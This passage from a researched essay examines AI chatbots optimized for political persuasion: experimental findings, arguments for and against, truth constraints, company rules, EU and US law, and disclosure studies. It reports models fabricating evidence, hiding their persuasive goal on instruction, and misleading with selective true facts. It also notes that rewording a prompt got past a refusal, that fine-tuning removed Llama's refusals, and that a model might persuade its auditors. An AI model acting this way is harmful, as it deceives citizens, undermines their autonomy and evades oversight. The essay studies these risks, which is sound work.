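This may be right in the long run, but distrust doesn't seem to build up until someone exposes the errors, and an opponent can't easily rebut claims made in a private conversation. In the first conspiracy experiment, before the researchers told anyone about the false claims, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued for the theory, and by only 0.37 among people whose chatbot had argued against it. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the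 model followed its instructions, the chatbots arguing against theories did slightly better on trust. People didn't penalize the less accurate chatbot much in either analysis.

People who used AI often were harder to sway in either direction, while people who trusted AI were easier to sway. The first finding is a hopeful sign for Stafford's view, because experience might teach some caution. But frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI.

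Scale and privileged access make the harm worse. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that powerful groups with access to the best training methods could gain a large advantage in shaping public opinion. The 2026 study adds that equal access wouldn't remove the problem. If both sides in a referendum rent the same company's model, the company can still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that chatbots have too many conversations with users for people to review, which makes gradual manipulation harder to notice.

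A campaign's chatbot may have little effect because few voters will talk with it. Suppose that 5,000 of the 70,000 voters in a constituency do, and that it wins over 2% of them from the rival candidate. Those 100 votes change the margin by 200, which decides only a very close race. Argyle also notes that US campaigns often have no effect on average and that opinions on well-known candidates are hard to change. Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

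These replies work fairly well for a single campaign but less well for the companies behind general-purpose chatbots, because those companies already have an audience. A company that optimized its chatbot to favor one policy could reach people who had only asked for help with a letter.

**Optimizing models for political persuasion treats citizens as targets.** This objection would remain even if every claim the model made were true. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) connects philosophers including Noggle and Seana Shiffrin with the worry that AI could undermine people's autonomy in forming their views, by deceiving them or bypassing their reason. On a demanding view of democratic debate, citizens owe one another reasons and should be open to receiving them. A chatbot instructed to persuade isn't open in this way, because its instructions forbid it to change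 sides, however good the voter's reply. The model would also get the same reward whether the voter ended up with a view they could defend or only gave a different rating on a survey.

Campaigns have a practical reason to care about how they use AI, because voters may dislike automated campaigning. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that if people see such campaigning as bad for public debate, it may have consequences well beyond its effect on their opinions.

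But human canvassers also work from scripts and lists of target voters, and they rarely switch parties while talking to a voter. A voter who hears a sound reason and can weigh it is still free to reject it, whatever the speaker's motive. A good argument doesn't seem to become disrespectful because software predicted that it would work.

That reply only covers persuasion that people can recognize as persuasion. The 2025 study used prompts that barred the model from revealing its goal, which would deprive a voter of a good reason to be cautious. Hiding the goal may not make the model much more persuasive, since warning conspiracy believers in the experiments that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly weaken its effect. A campaign that believes in its arguments would therefore lose little by saying who is speaking and why.

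### The case for

Few researchers argue outright that companies or campaigns should train models to change political opinions. The case for it comes mostly from people defending AI persuasion in general, and some of their arguments support ordinary chatbots better than ones optimized to persuade.

**Advocacy is a normal part of politics.** Argyle observes that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, writes that mass persuasion can be a legitimate means of social progress. Campaigns already test advertisements in randomized experiments and run the ones that move voters most. Optimizing a chatbot applies the same method to a new medium, and it would be odd to allow one and forbid the other without explaining the difference.

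One difference between human advocates and chatbots is accountability. An advocate can lose their reputation or job, and voters can ask them who is paying. Argyle describes a language model as a speaker with unclear motives and variable credibility. Chatbots also reduce the need for volunteers. A campaign that sends 5,000 volunteers to knock on doors must first convince 5,000 people that its cause is worth their evenings, while a campaign that uses a chatbot needs only money. Paid advertising made campaigns less dependent on volunteers long ago, so this concern applies to advertisements as well as optimized chatbots.

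**Arguments full of facts may leave people better informed.** This is Stafford's main reason for optimism. If models persuade by giving evidence, they have not found secret words that control people, and a relevant fact matters more than the psychological tricks that worry many commentators. Hackenburg and colleagues also say in the 2026 study that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, if its claims are accurate enough and people can absorb so many of them.

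Some evidence suggests that talking with a chatbot is informative. Tappin describes experiments in which people explored questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, searched the internet or did neither. The ChatGPT and search groups ended up with equally accurate beliefs, and both did better than the group that did neither. A later British study found the same pattern with more topics and newer models. Chatbots did less consistently well when compared with material written by scientific experts.

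*DeliberationBench* used a more ambitious standard, the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them discuss it in small groups and put questions to competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six chatbots, either about some of these proposals or about travel. Across the proposals, the policy conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the original polls had, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern.

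The chatbots' results only partly matched those of the original polls. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots left it essentially unchanged (+0.03). As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, similar changes of opinion can also come about in different ways.

A larger problem for the argument is that nobody had told the chatbots in these studies to change anyone's mind. The experiments suggest that people can learn from an ordinary chatbot that answers their questions, but a model trying to persuade picks facts that support one side, and more of them may be wrong. To show that optimization informs people, researchers would have to test whether people who talked with an optimized model knew more about both sides of the issue than people who talked with an ordinary one, and no study in this literature has done so.

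**Human campaigning is the fair baseline.** Tappin compares the problem with medical trials, where researchers test a new drug against the treatment patients would otherwise receive. A voter who doesn't hear from a chatbot may instead see a political ad, which is full of spin and selective evidence. By that standard, a chatbot that is wrong a tenth of the time might be an improvement. In Tappin's view, a chatbot that made voters switch parties using only accurate evidence and reasonable arguments "is not obviously harmful". In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so chatbots could turn out to be better or worse than human campaigning.

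The comparison should include the number of false claims as well as their share. Suppose a debater makes 4 claims and 75% are accurate, while a chatbot makes 37 and 90% are accurate. A smaller share of the chatbot's claims are false, but its listener hears about 4 false claims instead of 1, and about 33 true ones instead of 3.

It is also uncertain whether chatbots would replace misleading ads or add to them, in which case they might reach some people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Tappin thinks researchers need much better evidence about this. Even a chatbot that is no worse than the ads it replaces could be unacceptable, and Tappin agrees that we should want chatbots to do better than the average political ad.

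**If honest campaigns refuse to use persuasive AI, unscrupulous opponents may face no effective reply.** A reward model can make even a small open model highly persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people could use such a model to promote extreme ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries. Costello and colleagues think debunking chatbots might have an advantage over chatbots that promote conspiracy theories, because debunking changed what people were willing to post far more than promotion did.

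But the honest side may not need to optimize. Persuasion training and personal data added little to a strong commercial model that was already arguing with facts, so an ordinary model with good evidence may be an adequate defense. If both sides did optimize, much of their effect might cancel out, while the companies selling the models would gain customers and leverage. Stafford describes a pessimistic version of this race, in which each side gathers facts, then invents them, and finally tries to take control of the institutions that produce them. He doubts that this would destroy the value of facts, mostly because politics already works this way to some extent and people still agree about a good deal.

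### Truth constraints and selective truth

A middle position is to allow optimization only if the model is required to be truthful. Wei and colleagues recommend training that rewards how a model influences people as well as how much. Costello and colleagues think companies could build models that favor the truth, though this would take deliberate design and policy oversight. Their evidence on conspiracy theories is encouraging, because instructing the model to be accurate removed most of its ability to mislead.

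Costello and colleagues distinguish between local truth, which is whether each claim is true, and global truth, which is whether the conclusion the claims support is true. Requiring a model to make only true claims addresses only local truth, so a one-sided selection of facts can still mislead unless the listener also hears the other side.

Suppose there are ten true facts for a policy and ten against it. Each fact in favor should multiply a voter's odds of supporting the policy by 1.2, and each fact against should divide them by 1.2. A voter who starts at 50% and hears all 20 should stay at 50%. If the voter hears only the ten in favor and treats them as a fair sample, the odds rise to 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, or a probability of 86%. If the voter also hears five facts against, the odds fall to 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5, or 71%.

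Courts allow one-sided advocates because the other side can answer and a judge enforces the rules. Open political debate is somewhat similar, and Stafford relies on this when he points out that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other. In the example, hearing the opposing ten facts fully corrects the one-sided picture. But in a private conversation no opponent is there to answer, and if one side reaches twice as many voters, many people will hear only that side's facts.

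A stricter constraint could forbid misleading omissions as well as false statements. *ASSERT*'s test does this, but it needs reference material to judge omissions against. A company's records are enough to check an answer about whether a refund is pending. But much of the political argument about whether net zero is worth the cost is over which reference material to use, so an automated checker might favor one side without anyone noticing.

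Another approach is to change the reward. For a factual claim, let t be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let μ₀ and μ_T be the listener's belief before and after the conversation. Then a model could earn

reward = |μ₀ − t| − |μ_T − t|

If belief in a theory falls from 0.55 to 0.43, the model's reward is 0.12 if the theory is false and -0.12 if it is true. Unlike a reward for lowering belief, this would discourage the debunking chatbot from arguing against true theories. It would also penalize paltering, as long as someone measures the belief it distorts. But an opinion about what the government should do has no truth value t. The method could apply to the facts behind the opinion, such as what a policy has cost elsewhere, but someone would still have to choose which facts to include.

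Deliberative polls provide a standard based on a fair process, so they don't need a correct answer. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target. A model rewarded only for moving opinions the way such a poll did could do so by deceiving people, which would defeat the purpose of choosing a fair process.

A truth constraint therefore doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, because a model can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make. The constraint is still worth having because it removes invented evidence, but combining it with optimization may be riskier. Training that rewards persuasion and penalizes only false statements creates pressure toward misleading people with true ones, whereas a prompt asking for honesty does not. Researchers haven't tested whether models become more misleading in this way when they train on human listeners, but in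 the courtroom simulations, distortion was also harder than coercion to remove with penalties.

### Research that measures persuasion

Measuring persuasion is easier to justify than deploying it, because participants have consented and an ethics committee has reviewed the study. Companies and governments also need to know how persuasive a model is before they can decide whether to restrict it. Measurement matters for safety too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a model with its own goals might use persuasion on the people who audit it.

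Still, researchers studying the risks of AI persuasion expose participants to some of them. Committees at Oxford and MIT and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the 2025 study, and all participants gave informed consent. But the study's own fact-checking rated about 89,000 of its models' 466,769 claims (19%) inaccurate, and the researchers told one model to fabricate evidence. In the 2026 study, participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and part of the AI's effect on their opinions lasted for months.

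Costello and colleagues took the most care to undo the damage, using corrections from their second chatbot. They also kept the social media posts private so that the experiment wouldn't spread conspiracy theories. Researchers can make similar corrections in policy experiments. They can't declare a participant's new opinion on net zero mistaken, but they can tell the participant which of the chatbot's claims were false.

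Much of this research doesn't require building a more persuasive model. The 2026 study tested commercial models with a prompt that was already public, and *DeliberationBench* measured how chatbots change opinions in ordinary discussion. Training a model to persuade is necessary mainly for estimating what a determined group could achieve. Simulations like the courtroom trials can help with that estimate without exposing anyone to the model's arguments.

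The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labeled with changes of opinion could be used to train new persuasion models. The team released 24 example conversations and the measurements behind its results. Wei and colleagues published their training code, arguing that openness about the problem will help others build safer systems. The two decisions are compatible because the code trains small models against a simulated juror, whereas the transcripts record what worked on thousands of real people. But withholding most of the transcripts prevents outside researchers from rescoring the claims for accuracy or looking for misleading omissions that the original fact-checking missed.

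## Company rules, laws and disclosure

OpenAI bans campaigns from using its models to run chatbots that talk with voters, and EU law requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Both rules apply whether or not a chatbot's claims are true. In experiments, telling people they were talking with an AI did not change how much it persuaded them, but telling them it was trying to change their minds halved its effect.

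### What developers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's models to summarize polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write personalized messages to voters (even if a human reviews each one), choose which message each voter gets, or run a public chatbot.

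Most of the conversations in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues wouldn't count as campaigning under this definition, because they were about policies such as net zero. A chatbot arguing about net zero would break the rule during a referendum on it. At other times, its arguments might count as lobbying, which the help page doesn't define, or break OpenAI's separate ban on manipulating and deceiving people. A chatbot that urged people to vote for a candidate would break the rules even if everything it said was accurate.

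OpenAI's reason for the restriction has changed. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools were for personalized persuasion, and wouldn't allow campaign applications until it knew more. It now says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt. Experiments have since found that personal data adds little to the persuasiveness of a model that already argues with facts, which answers part of the original question.

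Other companies' rules focus more on deception. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. Google's December 2024 policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, the model family used in many of the persuasion experiments, forbids disinformation and passing off the model's output as human. These rules come closer to requiring accuracy, but a campaign whose chatbot gets facts wrong could say it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

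### How OpenAI wants its models to behave

Usage policies bind customers, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this commitment unchanged.

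The revised Spec lets a model take a side when someone asks it to, but the model should otherwise approach questions objectively, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which refers to the earlier Spec, says the company designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts to nudge a user in one direction. That would rule out paltering by ChatGPT on its own initiative, but it is less clear what this commitment requires when a customer has asked for the case for one side.

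In practice, the models mostly produce arguments for whatever position researchers assign. Before their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the 2025 information prompt to generate at least five opening messages from GPT-5.6 for each of 60 policy stances. They reported refusals for only one stance, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals", which the model refused to promote in 5 of 10 attempts. After they changed the wording to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", it complied in all 10 attempts.

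*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models may do better, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models still don't fully follow its rules.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and decides whether they are safe to release. Persuasion was one of its original risk categories, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

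Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception as a risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Another safety researcher, unaffiliated with OpenAI, thought it was reasonable to rely on terms of service and said persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

The ban on campaigning is still in force, but the point about testing looks weaker now. The models in the benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le were already public, but a company could use the same design before release. This would be slower and more expensive than an automated test, but a company can't learn from its terms of service whether its new model is more persuasive than the last one or less accurate when it persuades.

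### What the law requires

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act are relevant to persuasive chatbots. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule doesn't require companies to disclose the chatbot's purpose.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A campaign chatbot that invents evidence could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to show, because a voter who changes their mind about net zero doesn't obviously suffer significant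 harm.

The Act also classifies systems meant to influence elections, referendums or voting behavior as high-risk, except for tools that voters never encounter directly, such as campaign planning software. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which could affect how a company trains a campaign chatbot. However, the Act uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs its task, so a chatbot built to persuade could arguably count as accurate while making false claims. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

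A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires ads to carry a label and name their sponsor. If advertisers use personal data to choose who sees an ad, they must also explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that this regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they think its approach would suit chatbots better than a label that only identifies the AI.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation. Disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill wouldn't cover a false statistic about wind power. A 2025 executive order against "woke AI" applies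 to models that federal agencies buy and doesn't restrict how campaigns use theirs.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does it cover false claims? | Does it cover training for persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | No campaigning at scale and no deception | If they are deceptive | Not directly |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are talking with an AI | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or deception | Only if significant harm is likely | Not directly |
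| AI Act, high-risk duties | Manage the risks of systems meant to influence votes | Perhaps indirectly | Perhaps indirectly |
| EU political advertising rules | Label ads and name the sponsor | No | No |
| California's bot law | Don't mislead people about talking with a bot | Only alongside a hidden identity | No |

None of these rules forbids rewarding a model for changing people's opinions, and none sets a minimum share of accurate claims.

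### Telling people about the chatbot's goal

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the approach behind Article 50 in late July 2026, the week before it took effect. They randomly divided 1,500 British adults into three groups, and each person exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the same GPT-5.6 chatbot. The first group saw no disclosure. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the stance it would promote and quoted part of its prompt, including the order to hide its goal.

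The chatbot's server wasn't told which group each person was in, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the group. Support for the assigned policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the fuller disclosure. After statistical adjustment, the fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label's effect was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

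The label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

People who saw the fuller disclosure reported arguing back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier or leave sooner, but they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their goal voluntarily.

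The disclosure reduced persuasion much more than in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, where a similar warning made no clear difference. This may be because the British card also revealed the order to conceal the goal. A campaign that openly stated its purpose wouldn't need such an order, and disclosure might reduce its effect less. The experiment can't test this, because everyone in that group saw all the parts of the disclosure together.

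Some of the drop may also come from underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it did. In real campaigns, the disclosure could have a larger effect if it made people ignore the chatbot altogether, or a smaller one if they saw it so often that they stopped noticing it.

### Warning people about political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a different kind of message on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1 tried to change that view over three rounds, with instructions to persuade but not to fabricate evidence.

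Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. One was blank, and another said that AI systems in general can be biased. A "light" warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed. The "strong" warning added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

| Message | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (five-point scale) | Loss of persuasion |
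|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% (interval 9% to 35%) |
| Strong warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.86 | 28% (interval 16% to 40%) |

The general statement about bias had no measurable effect. The strong warning cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People given the strong warning also wrote more and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring a source they distrusted. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference in the warning's effect between Democrats and Republicans.

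The warnings made people more resistant to corrections that were meant to be accurate. People who saw the strong warning were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Calling a chatbot biased could therefore protect false beliefs as well as true ones, and a politician whose claims a chatbot keeps correcting would have an obvious reason to call it biased. However, the corrections relied on the model's own assessment of what economists agree on, and some resistance might be reasonable on a subject such as rent control.

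The strong warning also used true facts selectively. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group saw only the donation likely to make it suspicious.

Disclosing a chatbot's goal is fairer than this, because it gives everyone the same relevant information. But it doesn't separate true claims from false ones either. In the British experiment, disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect even though nearly all its claims were accurate. Neither experiment tested whether a warning helps people reject false claims in particular.

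### Open models

OpenAI enforces its rules by looking for misuse and restricting or closing accounts. That doesn't work on someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer. Meta's policy does apply to people who download Llama, but Meta can't see their conversations. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people use them for.

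Refusals built into an open model aren't much of an obstacle. Dalmiere and colleagues removed Llama's remaining refusals with some additional training. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o in the 2025 study relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o as its reward model, so a campaign copying this setup would still need an OpenAI account, which the company could close. OpenAI's November policy also bars customers from using its models to write training examples or score outputs for models intended as substitutes for its own. Training an open reward model instead would avoid both problems, if it worked well enough.

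For open models, the law reaches further than company policies. The AI Act exempts open-source systems from some rules, but not from the ban on manipulation, the disclosure rule or the high-risk duties, so a campaign can't avoid these by choosing an open model. They are harder to enforce when the conversations are private and the operator may be in another country. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit, because such disclosures depend on what the operator reports. If only honest campaigns complied, they could lose half of their persuasive effect while a dishonest rival kept all of it.

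Regulators may find it easier to monitor how campaigns reach people than to monitor which model they use. A campaign that runs a chatbot on a private server still has to reach voters, usually through ads or text messages that other companies carry. An ad inviting people to chat with the bot about a referendum could count as political advertising under the EU rules. It would then have to name its sponsor, although those rules don't cover the conversation that follows.
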